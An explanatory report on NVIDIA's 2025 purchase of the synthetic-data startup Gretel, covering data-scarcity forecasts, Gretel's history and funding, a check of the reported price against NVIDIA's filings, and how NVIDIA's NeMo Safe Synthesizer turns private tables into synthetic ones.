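# NVIDIA's acquisition of the synthetic data company Gretel

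## What is synthetic data, and what did Gretel sell?

In March 2025 the chip maker NVIDIA bought Gretel, a San Diego company whose software generated artificial data for training AI models. Wired first reported the deal on 19 March in *Nvidia Bets Big on Synthetic Data*, citing two people with direct knowledge of it, and wrote that Gretel's roughly 80 employees would move to NVIDIA.

Synthetic data is data that a computer program or an AI model produces, whereas ordinary data records real people or events. For example, a synthetic version of a bank's card payment records would list invented payments by invented customers, with much the same spread of amounts, dates and balances. No row should describe a real person, but if the software works well, the patterns across the rows are close enough to the real ones that a fraud-detection model can learn from either list.

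The term covers two rather different activities. In one, an organisation replaces sensitive data with artificial data, mostly in tables such as patient records or bank transactions. Ana-Maria Cretu, who studies the privacy of synthetic data at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, gave Wired the example of a hospital that wants an AI model to track a certain type of cancer but has records from only 1,000 patients. A program can learn the patterns in those records and generate more like them. Cretu says this can give the hospital a fuller dataset, help it correct biases in the original, and provide data to share with a software partner when it cannot disclose the real records. She claimed only "some privacy protection" for the method. The extra records also contain no new observations of the disease, so if only five of the 1,000 patients had a rare form of it, all the artificial cases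 of that form would still be based on those five.

The other activity is making new text or worked examples to train a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from large amounts of text how to predict and generate more. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge general collection of text, most of it from the web. Later, in fine-tuning, someone trains the model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a few thousand questions about insurance claims with good answers. People can write those questions and answers, which is slow and can be expensive, or another LLM can write them. Often there is no original table to imitate and no patient whose privacy needs protecting. Cretu told Wired that, for LLMs, synthetic data has become a catch-all for increasing the amount of data over time. Meta trained its Llama 3 model partly on data from the earlier Llama 2, and Microsoft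 used synthetic data for its small model Phi-3. They did so despite the worry about model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

### Why developers want more data

LLMs have grown by training on more text, and the supply of human writing is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the standard estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text. A token is a piece of text averaging about 0.8 of an English word, so this is about 240 trillion words. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and allows for training on the same text more than once. It is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. If trends continued, developers would be using the whole stock at some point between 2026 and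 2032 (an 80% interval). No newer estimate seems to have replaced this one, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still relies on the same range of dates.

The forecast depends on how fast demand for text grows. The computation in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens. For a fixed amount of computation, the best results come at around 20 tokens per parameter, so the two should grow together, and the ideal amount of text rises with the square root of the computation. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the computation developers use for pre-training grows fourfold a year, while text on the web grows by 3%. The demand for text therefore doubles every year and will quickly overtake the supply, even if the supply is several times larger than estimated.

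Companies also have a commercial reason to use up text faster than the 20-to-1 rule implies. Training a smaller model on more text, known as overtraining, makes it cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers might profitably overtrain by a factor of as much as 100. Developers would exhaust the stock of text by 2027 if they overtrained by a factor of five, and by 2025 if they did so by a factor of 100. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of ten.

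There are good reasons not to treat any of these dates as a firm deadline. In 2022 the Epoch researchers predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They moved the date later after other researchers found that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections such as books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold, and that models could reread a dataset several times without much harm, which raised it a further two to five times. Models can also learn more from the same amount of text than they used to. *Pre-training under infinite compute* describes experiments that held the training text at 200 million tokens, a tiny amount, and used extra computation on larger models and on combinations of several models. It estimates that a standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match the result. Stanford HAI also reported that developers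 increasingly improve their models by pruning and cleaning the text they already have. However, some leading AI researchers have said publicly that the good text is already gone, which they call "peak data".

Meanwhile, website owners have been withdrawing part of the supply of training data. They usually do this with robots.txt, a file that lists the automated crawlers that may not collect a site's pages. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, found that in less than a year these files had come to restrict about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and that the sites' terms of service placed some restriction on nearly 45%. News publishers have gone much further. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training bots* (Tobitt, January 2026) reported that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked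 at least one crawler that gathers training data.

Reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared 3,369 reputable sites with 710 misinformation sites and found that 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler in May 2025, while 9.1% of the misinformation sites did. The study did not test whether this makes models worse, but a developer who obeys every robots.txt file is left with a less reliable selection of news.

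Obeying the files is voluntary, however. Tobitt noted that AI companies can ignore them or buy the content from third parties who scrape it, so the figures measure refusals better than they measure lost data. Companies that stand between websites and their visitors are introducing firmer barriers. One is Cloudflare, whose network serves more than 20% of web domains. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September Cloudflare would by default block training crawlers from pages with advertisements on all newly registered customer domains. Crawlers that collect pages for both search and training, including Google's, would count as training crawlers for any customer who had chosen to block training.

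Privacy law creates a different kind of data shortage. Hospitals, banks and insurers hold many detailed records, but rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limit what they may do with information about identifiable people, and their own policies often limit it further. As a result, people who want to build something with the data cannot get access to it. Villalobos and colleagues left private data out of their count partly for this reason, judging that legal problems and the scattering of records among competing owners made large-scale use unlikely. Gretel set out to solve this lack of access.

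### Gretel before the sale

Gretel's founders came from security and intelligence work. Alex Watson had sold an earlier company, Harvest.ai, to Amazon in 2016 and then worked at Amazon Web Services, its cloud computing arm. He saw customers there struggle to make data available safely, according to AIM Research's *When It Comes to Synthetic Data Gretel AI Is a Name You Need to Know*. Ali Golshan had founded two startups, Cyphort and StackRox. He told the investment firm Unusual Ventures that Watson and the third founder, John Myers, had come from the US National Security Agency.

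Wired names those three founders, but the venture capital firm Greylock, an early investor, counts a fourth, Laszlo Bock, formerly of Google, who sat on Gretel's board. Wired and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia reportedly acquires Gretel for $320M+ to strengthen AI training tools* (2025) give 2019 as the founding year, while Gretel's own fact sheet for customers, *The Synthetic Data Platform for Enterprise Developers*, gives 2020. Greylock's first investment and Gretel's first public test version both date from 2020, so the founders probably began work some months before the company had much to show. Watson was the first chief executive. Golshan later took over that role, and Watson ran the product.

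Watson told TechCrunch, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *A Group of Ex-NSA and Amazon Engineers Are Building a 'GitHub For Data'*, that software developers who need customer records to test a program could often use a sample instead, or data that merely looked real. The founders wanted to build a version for data of GitHub, a service programmers use to share code and track changes to it. Greylock's Ramaswamy (2020), in *The GitHub of Data*, described the tools of that period, which let developers anonymise a dataset or use it to generate a synthetic one. Early users made artificial patient records that medical organisations could share with one another, and a games business could balance gender and ethnicity in its data. The company took its name from the fairy tale of Hansel and Gretel, who leave a trail of breadcrumbs, because it wanted to help people avoid leaving a digital one. By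 October 2021 SiliconANGLE was calling the business "privacy engineering-as-a-service".

In the fact sheet, Gretel advertised "zero-risk data" with all the statistical value of the original. It also sold "tunable privacy levels", up to differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a program outputs). CRN's *Nvidia Buys Synthetic Data Startup Gretel To Boost AI, LLMs* (2025) described how users could adjust the balance between fidelity to the original data and anonymity. The need for this adjustment implies that customers could not have full fidelity and full anonymity together, contrary to Gretel's advertising.

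After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, companies that had come to Gretel to make data safe also wanted data for training and fine-tuning LLMs. "We never really thought about the context of running out of data," Golshan told Fortune's Goldman (2024), in *Companies crave fresh data to train AI models*; "that was a ChatGPT moment". Gretel built Navigator for these customers, releasing a test version in November 2023 and making it generally available in June 2024.

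Unlike the earlier tools, Navigator did not require customers to supply any data. A user described a table in plain English or in SQL, the standard database query language, and the system filled it in. In the example given with Microsoft's catalogue entry for the product, *Gretel Navigator Tabular*, the user asks for bank transactions with columns for the customer's name, an eight-character customer number, the date, amount, type and category, and the running balance after each transaction. The balance column makes the task harder because every balance has to agree with the amounts before it. The system could produce millions of such records. Users could also give it an existing table to edit or extend.

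Several LLMs worked together to process the prompt, in what Gretel called a "compound" AI system. They included models that Gretel had fine-tuned on data from about ten industries, including healthcare, finance and manufacturing. In its launch text on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, Gretel said early users were using Navigator to train general LLMs and smaller specialised ones, fine-tune models for new tasks, write test questions for AI systems that look up documents, and fill sales demonstrations with plausible data. The company had expanded from disguising records to also generating training data.

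This move weakened one of Golshan's arguments. When Goldman objected that synthetic data might be inferior, or that AI might end up training on its own errors, Golshan answered that Gretel's work typically began with a seed of the customer's real data, which set "the boundaries and the gates" for everything that followed. This is a fair reply for a bank that extends its own transaction records, but it does not cover a table that Navigator invents from a description. In that case, the only guides to what real transactions look like are what the underlying LLMs learned in training and the judgement of the person who checks the output.

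According to Wired, Gretel took existing open-source models, fine-tuned them, added differential privacy and safety features, and sold the package. It did not try to compete with OpenAI or Google in building frontier models, the most capable and expensive LLMs. Building on existing models was probably the only realistic course for a company that raised little more than $67 million in total. Gretel could benefit whenever someone else released a better open model, but a rival could start from the same one. Goldman named three other startups pursuing the same market, SynthLabs, Synthetaic and Clearbox AI.

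For a firm of 80 people, Gretel had prominent customers and partners, including Google, the accounting firm EY, the gene-sequencing company Illumina, the hospital group Medstar Health, the games company Riot Games and the US Department of Justice. By March 2025 it claimed more than 150,000 developers as users, a figure that is not a count of paying customers. Much of its reach came through the large cloud companies, where customers already kept their data. In late 2023 Gretel signed a collaboration agreement with AWS and a partnership with Microsoft, and in October 2024 it joined with Google Cloud to offer synthetic data inside BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large tables. Microsoft added Navigator to its catalogue of AI models in January 2025. The announcement, *Introducing Gretel Navigator to Azure AI Foundry Model Catalog* (Dom_Rob, 2025), recommended it for writing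 question-and-answer pairs at a chosen level of expertise, to be used as fine-tuning data.

In June 2024, nine months before NVIDIA acquired Gretel, Golshan told Goldman that the company would next build an exchange for synthetic data and models. This would have joined Gretel's old business to its new one. A hospital or a bank would train a generator on its private records, with a mathematical guarantee that the records were safe, and outsiders would pay to draw artificial data from it. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic could then learn from private data without negotiating a licence with each owner.

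## What is known about the deal and its price?

Both companies have confirmed the purchase, but neither appears to have published a price. The only figures come from two unnamed people quoted in Wired's *Nvidia Bets Big on Synthetic Data*, who said NVIDIA paid a nine-figure sum that exceeded Gretel's most recent valuation of $320 million. Spokespeople for both companies declined to comment for the article.

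Other outlets could add little. When MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2025) appeared the same afternoon, NVIDIA had again declined to comment, and Gretel and its investors had not immediately replied. SiliconANGLE discussed the benefits of the deal that evening "presuming the acquisition report is correct". Articles that repeat "more than $320 million" add no weight to the figure, because they all depend on Wired's two sources. Wired described both as having direct knowledge, so the figure is better than rumour, but readers cannot tell which side of the deal they were on, and sellers generally like it to be known that their company sold for more than its last valuation.

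Golshan, Watson and Myers later announced on Gretel's blog that the company had joined NVIDIA. Plushcap's *April 2025 Summaries* (2025), part of an index of company blogs, lists the post under that month. Its summary of the post describes plans to combine Gretel's platform with NVIDIA's tools and mentions no price. NVIDIA also confirmed the purchase in *Alex Watson*, an undated staff biography, which states that Watson joined in 2025 "with the acquisition of Gretel".

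The exact closing date is not public. CRN, citing Wired, wrote that NVIDIA completed the deal on 19 March, but that is the day Wired published its article, which gives no completion date. The founders' post suggests that the deal had closed by the end of April. Some later rewrites of the news give wrong dates. SignalBase's *NVIDIA Acquires Gretel for $320 Million to Enhance AI Technology Integration* (2025) dates the deal to 22 April and treats the $320 million minimum as the exact price. Latif's *Nvidia Acquires Gretel to Enhance AI Training Data* (2025) repeats the March news under the date 21 October.

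### Funding and the $320 million valuation

Gretel raised money from investors in three main rounds. The most detailed record is *Gretel IPO*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. Forge estimates valuations from certificates of incorporation, the legal documents that set out a company's classes of shares. The page needs some care because it also wrongly states that Gretel "became a public company" through the sale.

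| Round | Date | Amount raised | Price per share | Estimated valuation after the round | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | March 2020 | $3.5 million | $0.15 | $24.7 million | Greylock, Moonshots Capital, Village Global |
| Series A | October 2020 | $12 million | $0.32 | $56.1 million | Greylock |
| Series B | October 2021 | $52.2 million | $1.50 | $312.4 million | Anthos Capital, Greylock, Moonshots Capital |

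The dates in the table come from Forge. Gretel announced the Series A on 16 November 2020, about six weeks after Forge's date, in a post by Watson (2020), *Gretel.ai Raises $12 Million in Series A*. Gretel's press release on the last round, *Gretel.ai Closes $50 Million Series B Round for Privacy Engineering*, names Anthos Capital as the lead investor and adds Section 32 as a participant.

In their reports of the sale, SiliconANGLE put this funding at $65.5 million and Wired, using data from the research firm PitchBook, put it at more than $67 million. The difference comes from the Series B, which Gretel announced as $50 million and Forge puts at $52.2 million. Those figures give totals of $65.5 million and $67.7 million. Gretel may have rounded the number down for the press release, or sold more shares afterward. The gap is too small to affect what follows.

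The $320 million valuation almost certainly dates from the same round. Goldman described the Series B as Gretel's latest funding in June 2024, and there is no sign of another round before the sale. Forge's estimate of $312.4 million is close to Wired's figure. *Gretel*, an entry in a Spanish government directory of startups, gives $335 million. Such estimates can differ because people count shares and unexercised options differently.

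By the time of the sale, the valuation was almost three and a half years old. Investors had set it more than a year before ChatGPT came out, when Gretel was still mainly a privacy company. It is therefore a poor guide to what Gretel was worth in 2025, after the company had started selling training data for LLMs. The Spanish directory also roughly estimates that Gretel's revenue grew from $1.3 million in 2021 to $8.6 million in 2023. If these figures are about right, a price of $320 million was about 37 times Gretel's 2023 revenue.

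That price would be about 4.8 times all the money Gretel had raised, and $4 million for each of its roughly 80 employees. If the number of shares had not changed since 2021, a sale at the floor price of $320 million would have made each share worth about $1.54. Seed investors would have made ten times their money, while those who bought at $1.50 in the Series B would have gained 2% in more than three years. Any shares or options that Gretel had issued to staff since then would have lowered these returns. According to Forge's record, Series B investors had the right to recover what they had paid before ordinary shareholders received anything.

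Gretel does not seem to have been desperate to sell. In June 2024 Golshan told Goldman that the company had "about two years of runway", meaning enough cash to cover its costs until about mid-2026. If so, it would have had more than a year of cash left when NVIDIA bought it. But Golshan was describing his own company as its chief executive, and startups usually want to raise their next round well before the money runs out.

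### Does the price fit NVIDIA's accounts?

NVIDIA's quarterly accounts offer a partial check on what Wired's sources said. NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2025) covers the quarter from 27 January to 27 April 2025, which includes the date of the Wired report. Neither the financial statements nor the note on goodwill and intangible assets names Gretel or any other company that NVIDIA acquired. The same is true of NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the following quarter. These omissions are unsurprising because accounting rules require details only of acquisitions that are material to the buyer. NVIDIA's revenue for the first of these quarters was $44.1 billion, of which $320 million is about 0.7%.

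The filings give combined totals for all acquisitions. The second-quarter figures are NVIDIA's half-year totals minus its first-quarter totals.

| | Quarter to 27 April 2025 | Quarter to 27 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid for acquisitions, net of cash acquired | $383 million | $294 million |
| Employee share awards taken over | $22 million | none |
| Increase in goodwill | $310 million | $257 million |
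| Increase in acquired intangible assets, before amortisation | $108 million | $46 million |

The first two rows show what NVIDIA visibly paid. "Net of cash acquired" means minus the money in the acquired companies' bank accounts. The share awards are included because startup employees often hold shares or options that they fully own only if they stay for some years. A buyer can replace these with its own awards, and the part employees have already earned counts towards the purchase price.

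The two rows total $405 million for the quarter to 27 April. If NVIDIA paid more than $320 million of that for Gretel, it spent at most about $85 million on all other acquisitions. This is quite possible, since it spent only $39 million on acquisitions in the same quarter of the previous year. Wired's figure therefore fits the accounts, provided that Gretel was by far the largest acquisition of the quarter.

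NVIDIA's accounts also make the upper part of Wired's range look unlikely. "Nine figures" could mean $900 million, but the accounts show less than half that spent on all acquisitions in the quarter ending 27 April. If the deal closed by then and the visible payments are the whole price, NVIDIA paid between $320 million and about $405 million, plus whatever cash Gretel held. A closing in the next quarter fits the accounts less well, because NVIDIA's net cash spending on acquisitions in that quarter was only $294 million, below the reported minimum of $320 million.

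The other two rows show how NVIDIA's accountants classified what it had bought. When one company buys another, its accountants first value everything they can identify separately, such as software, customer contracts and patents. They record the rest of the price as goodwill, which covers things like the skills of the staff and possible future products. In the quarter to 27 April, goodwill rose by almost three times as much as identifiable intangible assets did. One would expect this from the purchase of a young software company with modest revenue, but the figures combine all the acquisitions, so nobody outside NVIDIA can work out Gretel's share. The rise in goodwill also isn't independent evidence for the price, since accountants calculate it from the price.

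### Why the accounts do not prove it

The price Wired's sources had in mind could differ from the amounts in the filing for several reasons. The simplest is that the accounts subtract any cash the acquired company held. If Gretel still had $20 million in the bank, a price of $320 million would appear as $300 million, leaving $105 million for other purchases instead of $85 million. The effect cannot have been very large, because Gretel had raised only $67.7 million and had been spending it for five years.

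NVIDIA could also have agreed to pay part of the price later, for example once Gretel had met certain targets. The cash figure would not include such a payment, but accountants would normally count its estimated value in the purchase price, which would increase goodwill. Goodwill and acquired intangible assets together rose by $418 million, only $13 million more than the visible payments, and ordinary items such as deferred taxes could explain that gap. Large deferred payments therefore seem unlikely, although the totals are too coarse to rule them out.

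Retention pay is the most serious problem. A company that buys a startup for its people often promises them cash or shares if they stay for several years, and press reports may include these promises in the price. Accountants treat them as pay for future work, so they do not appear as money spent on acquisitions. In its results for the same quarter, NVIDIA (2025) listed "certain compensation charges" among its acquisition-related costs, alongside transaction costs and the amortisation of intangible assets. The portion of these costs within operating expenses fell to $37 million from $43 million the quarter before, so it shows no jump that might indicate a large new retention package.

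But much of any such package would probably be NVIDIA shares, which would be almost impossible to find because NVIDIA granted its staff share awards worth about $4.7 billion in that quarter alone. A promise of $100 million to Gretel's employees would be about 2% of that. If Wired's sources included retention pay in their figure, NVIDIA could have paid Gretel's shareholders less than $320 million. If they left it out, the full cost to NVIDIA could be well above the visible $405 million.

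NVIDIA's other reported purchase that spring makes Gretel's price even harder to assess. On 27 March, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia close to acquiring AI cloud provider Lepton AI* (2025) cited a report in The Information that NVIDIA was in advanced talks to buy Lepton, a cloud startup with about 20 employees, for several hundred million dollars. NVIDIA reportedly bought it in April and had announced a service called DGX Cloud Lepton by 28 May. Even if "several hundred million" meant only $200 million, that would be about $10 million per employee, compared with $4 million for Gretel.

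Gretel at $320 million and Lepton at $200 million would total $520 million, which is $115 million more than NVIDIA visibly paid for all its acquisitions in the quarter to 27 April. The Lepton purchase may have closed after that date. NVIDIA visibly paid another $294 million in the following quarter, bringing the total for the two quarters to $699 million. After $320 million for Gretel, that would leave $379 million for Lepton and everything else. Otherwise, retention pay may have made up a large part of one or both reported prices, or the sources may have exaggerated. These explanations can't be distinguished without a closing date for Lepton, but the later closing is the simplest, and it is consistent with Wired's figure for Gretel.

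### Did competition authorities review the deal?

No review of the Gretel purchase is on public record, but that is weak evidence that none took place. US law requires companies planning certain mergers to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait before closing, according to the FTC's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2025). From late February 2025, this requirement generally applied to deals worth more than $126.4 million. Even the lowest price consistent with Wired's report would exceed that threshold.

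That did not automatically make a filing necessary. For deals of up to $505.8 million, but not larger ones, the requirement also depended on the size of the two companies. NVIDIA was large enough. An acquired company outside manufacturing, such as Gretel, generally met the size test only if it had total assets of at least $25.3 million or annual sales of at least $252.9 million. Gretel's sales were far below that, so whether the deal met the test probably depended on how much of its investors' money Gretel still had. It had raised $67.7 million and had been spending it since 2020, so its assets could have been above or below $25.3 million.

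If NVIDIA did file, the public would not necessarily know, because the agencies keep merger filings confidential. But the FTC explains that when the agencies end the waiting period early, the law requires them to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Companies could again get this early clearance from February 2025, according to the American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026).

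No FTC notice clearing the Gretel deal has come to light. There was one for NVIDIA's planned $5 billion investment in the chip maker Intel, which was more than 15 times the reported minimum price for Gretel. Reuters' *Nvidia-Intel deal cleared by US antitrust agencies* (2025) cited that notice in December. NVIDIA may not have needed to file for Gretel, or it may have filed and waited out the standard 30-day waiting period, which would have produced no notice. If it did file and wait, the companies must have agreed to the deal at least a month before they could complete it, so Wired's sources may have been describing a signed agreement that had not yet closed.

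## How does the software turn private records into synthetic ones?

NVIDIA now uses an open-source tool called NeMo Safe Synthesizer to make artificial versions of private tables, which was Gretel's original business. NVIDIA does not seem to have said outright that the tool grew out of Gretel's products, but it closely resembles them. Gretel graded its synthetic tables on Field Distribution Stability, Field Correlation Stability and Deep Structure Stability, and tested their privacy with 360 simulated attacks. NVIDIA's *Evaluation*, a guide to Safe Synthesizer's scores, lists the same three measures, with "column" in place of "field", and the same number of attacks. Plushcap's *Navigator Fine Tuning is Now Generally Available* describes a Gretel product that could learn numbers, categories, free text and sequences of events in a single model, and Safe Synthesizer handles the same mix.

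NVIDIA most clearly acknowledges Gretel's influence on one component, the model that finds personal details in text. NVIDIA's *GLiNER-PII Model Overview* (2025) describes it as "inspired by" Gretel's models for the same task.

In this invented example, Maria Keller is one of 5,000 patients in a hospital's table. The middle column below shows her record after the tool replaces her personal details, and the last column shows a row the tool might generate at the end.

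| | Original record | After replacement | A generated row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Maria Keller | Denise Okafor | Paul Brandt |
| Record number | 4471902 | 4471902 | 4470318 |
| City | Tucson | Dayton | Salem |
| Age | 71 | 71 | 68 |
| Diagnosis | atrial fibrillation | atrial fibrillation | atrial fibrillation |
| Drug | apixaban | apixaban | apixaban |
| Nights in hospital | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Note | Maria, a retired harpist, fell at home. | Denise, a retired harpist, fell at home. | Paul, a retired teacher, felt faint at home. |

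### Replacing personal details

Before training, the tool sets aside 5% of the records for later tests. It also looks for personally identifiable information (PII), which is any detail that can identify a person, such as a name, address or account number. An LLM classifies each column by its contents, such as surnames or phone numbers. In free text, such as Maria's note, the smaller GLiNER-PII model marks individual words and phrases.

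Users can choose how the software replaces the personal details it finds. The options in NVIDIA's *PII Replacement* include a generic tag such as "first_name", a scrambled code, and a realistic substitute. Realistic substitutes keep the table looking natural. For example, Maria Keller becomes Denise Okafor and Tucson becomes Dayton.

Her record number, however, does not change, because the default settings leave out medical record numbers. They also leave out health insurance numbers, bank account numbers, ages and dates. They do cover names, addresses, phone and fax numbers, email addresses, social security and tax numbers, and payment cards. NVIDIA trained GLiNER-PII to recognise the omitted types too, but users have to add them to the settings themselves. A hospital that accepted the defaults would train its model on real record numbers.

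The detector also makes mistakes. NVIDIA reports its accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of PII that the detector finds (recall) with the share of its detections that are correct (precision). A perfect score is 1. GLiNER-PII scored 0.64 and 0.70 on two outside test sets, and 0.87 on the synthetic collection that also supplied its training data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron PII* reports a recall of 92% and an F1 score of 0.64. If both figures come from the same test, precision is only about 49%, so about half of the detections are false alarms. False alarms are the safer kind of error because they only replace harmless words, while a missed name goes on to the next stage. At 92% recall, the detector would miss about 400 names if each of the hospital's 5,000 notes contained one.

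Replacing details makes the records less useful too. If asthma were unusually common in Tucson, swapping the cities at random would hide the pattern. Some of the details left unchanged could still identify Maria to someone who knew her, since there can't be many 71-year-old retired harpists with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat.

The LLM that classifies the columns presumably sees samples of the real values, so it matters where the model runs. Users can connect the tool to outside services, including NVIDIA Build, but NVIDIA tells them in *NeMo Safe Synthesizer* not to send confidential or personal data there.

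### Training a model on the rows

The tool next writes each row as text in JSON, a standard format that pairs every column name with its value. Maria's row becomes something like this:

`{"name": "Denise Okafor", "record_number": 4471902, "city": "Dayton", "age": 71, "diagnosis": "atrial fibrillation", "drug": "apixaban", "nights": 3, "note": "Denise, a retired harpist, fell at home."}`

It then fine-tunes an LLM on thousands of these lines. The default is SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Pipeline Overview* lists two others that the company has tested extensively, a version of TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and one of Mistral with seven billion. All three are small by current standards.

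During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token from the tokens before it. By the time it reaches the drug in Maria's row, it has processed her age and diagnosis. If it gives a low probability to apixaban, a blood thinner that doctors often prescribe for atrial fibrillation, the training program adjusts the model to raise that probability. One row has little effect, but over thousands of rows the model can keep reducing its errors only by learning which drugs go with which diagnoses and ages.

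This amounts to learning the probability of a whole row as a product of smaller predictions:

P(row) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × … × P(xₙ given x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each x is one token. The equation holds however a table's columns are related, so nobody has to specify those relationships in advance. NVIDIA's *Private by Design*, written by the tool's developers, calls this ability to learn from rows written as text their "core insight". The model has probably also come across both atrial fibrillation and apixaban in pre-training, which gives it a head start.

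Adjusting all three billion parameters would take a great deal of memory. Safe Synthesizer avoids this with a method called Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA). Most of an LLM's parameters are in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves an original matrix W fixed and adds to it the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, or four million numbers. If B has 2,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 2,000 columns, their product is the same size as W, but B and A together contain only 64,000 numbers, 1.6% as many. B normally starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before. Training then changes only B and A. Training so few numbers limits how much the model can change, but imitating one table is a narrow task that usually doesn't need more.

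When training ends, the tool saves the small matrices as a separate file called an adapter. This file contains everything the model has learned about the hospital's patients, including anything it has memorised, so the hospital should treat it as sensitive too.

### Generating new rows

To make synthetic records, the tool loads the adapter onto the original model and generates new lines of JSON. The model generates each line one token at a time, picking at random but favouring tokens with higher probabilities. After it has generated a patient's age as 68 and diagnosis as atrial fibrillation, apixaban is a likely choice of drug. Paul Brandt's record therefore reflects many patients in the table and is not based on any single one.

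NVIDIA describes this as "no one-to-one mapping" between synthetic and original records. That is a fair description of the method, but synthetic records may still contain details from the originals. The model trained on Maria's real record number and the phrase "a retired harpist", and it could reproduce either.

The tool checks each row and discards invalid ones. Users can also switch on structured generation, which restricts the model to the expected format as it generates text. Gretel's earlier open-source library similarly let users train a model, generate any number of new lines, and add a validator to reject lines that broke their rules.

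A row can be in the correct format and still make no sense, though. *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling* points out that a synthetic patient record can match each column's overall statistics but be clinically impossible. An example would be a man with a complicated pregnancy. A model that has learned the relations between columns should rarely produce such a row, but NVIDIA's *Tabular Fine-Tuning* offers "no guarantee" that it will preserve fixed pairings of values. If every diagnosis has its own billing code, for instance, the company advises users to merge the two columns before training or filter out mismatches afterwards.

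### How does this compare with older methods?

Before LLMs, one common approach was to fit an explicit statistical model. A simple version records the spread of values in each column and the correlation between each pair of columns, then draws random rows that match. This is fast and easy to inspect, but it can miss relationships that involve three or more columns. For example, doctors generally give apixaban for atrial fibrillation, but warfarin if the patient also has a mechanical heart valve. Pairwise correlations capture this poorly because the right drug depends on the combination of conditions.

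A generative adversarial network (GAN) can learn such combinations by training two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into rows, the discriminator learns to distinguish those rows from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. Training can be unstable, and the generator may end up producing only a few convincing types of row. A typical GAN for tables also isn't given the meaning of the entries beforehand, so it treats apixaban and warfarin as two arbitrary labels, and it can't write a doctor's note. Gretel used to offer a GAN called ACTGAN, which *Benchmarking the Fidelity and Utility of Synthetic Relational Data* (2024) lists alongside TabularLSTM, an older kind of sequence model.

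NVIDIA does not appear to have published a comparison of Safe Synthesizer with these methods. The closest substitute for Safe Synthesizer is GReaT, an earlier research system that also fine-tunes an LLM on the rows of a table. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) compares GReaT with several other generators on five public datasets. The scores appear to show how well a prediction model performs after training on each version of the data. Higher scores are better except on the Diamonds dataset, where the score measures error.

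| Dataset | Real data | GReaT (LLM) | CTGAN (GAN) | TabDDPM (diffusion) | SMOTE (interpolation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.921 | 0.906 | 0.877 | 0.910 | 0.900 |
| Blood | 0.735 | 0.613 | 0.796 | 0.686 | 0.703 |
| Car | 0.979 | 0.952 | 0.792 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Default | 0.772 | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.761 | 0.749 |
| Diamonds | 837 | 984 | 1,521 | 949 | 860 |

GReaT beat the GAN on every dataset except Blood, but it lost on all five to TabDDPM, a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic rows in many small steps. Even SMOTE, a 2002 technique that creates a new row partway between two similar real ones, beat GReaT on three datasets and practically tied with it on Default. SMOTE is a poor choice for private data because its rows lie so close to real people's records, but its scores are a useful check on claims for more elaborate methods. The Blood results deserve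 little weight because the dataset is small and the GAN's output scored higher than the real data, which suggests that chance had a lot to do with the ranking.

These results do not apply directly to Safe Synthesizer. GReaT uses GPT-2, a much older and smaller model than SmolLM3. The five datasets also contain only numbers and categories, so they don't test an LLM's main advantage, which is handling those columns and free text in one model. If a hospital's table has no notes, the case for an LLM is weaker than NVIDIA's account implies, and a diffusion model would be worth trying first.

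### The Synthetic Quality Score

Safe Synthesizer ends each job with a report containing two scores out of 10. One is the Data Privacy Score, which estimates how well the output withstands attempts to learn about the original patients. The other is the Synthetic Quality Score (SQS), which measures how closely the synthetic table resembles the data that the model trained on. The SQS has five components:

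- **Column Distribution Stability** compares the spread of values in each column with the original, using a measure called the Jensen-Shannon distance. The distance is zero if the two spreads are identical.
- **Column Correlation Stability** calculates the correlation between every pair of columns in both tables and averages the differences.
- **Deep Structure Stability** looks for patterns across many columns at once. It uses principal component analysis, which condenses the columns into a few combinations that account for most of the variation, and compares how the two tables are spread along them.
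- **Text Structure Similarity** compares the numbers of sentences, words and characters in free text.
- **Text Semantic Similarity** compares meaning. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the tool measures how closely the lists from the two tables align. It uses the 5% of records set aside earlier to penalise output that merely repeats the training text.

The first three apply to columns of numbers and categories. NVIDIA's *sqs_score*, a page of the tool's source code, combines them with nearly equal weights:

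table score = (1.00 × correlation + 0.86 × distribution + 0.84 × deep structure) ÷ 2.70

For free text, meaning makes up 70% of the score and structure 30%. The overall score is the average of the table and text scores, weighted by the number of columns of each type.

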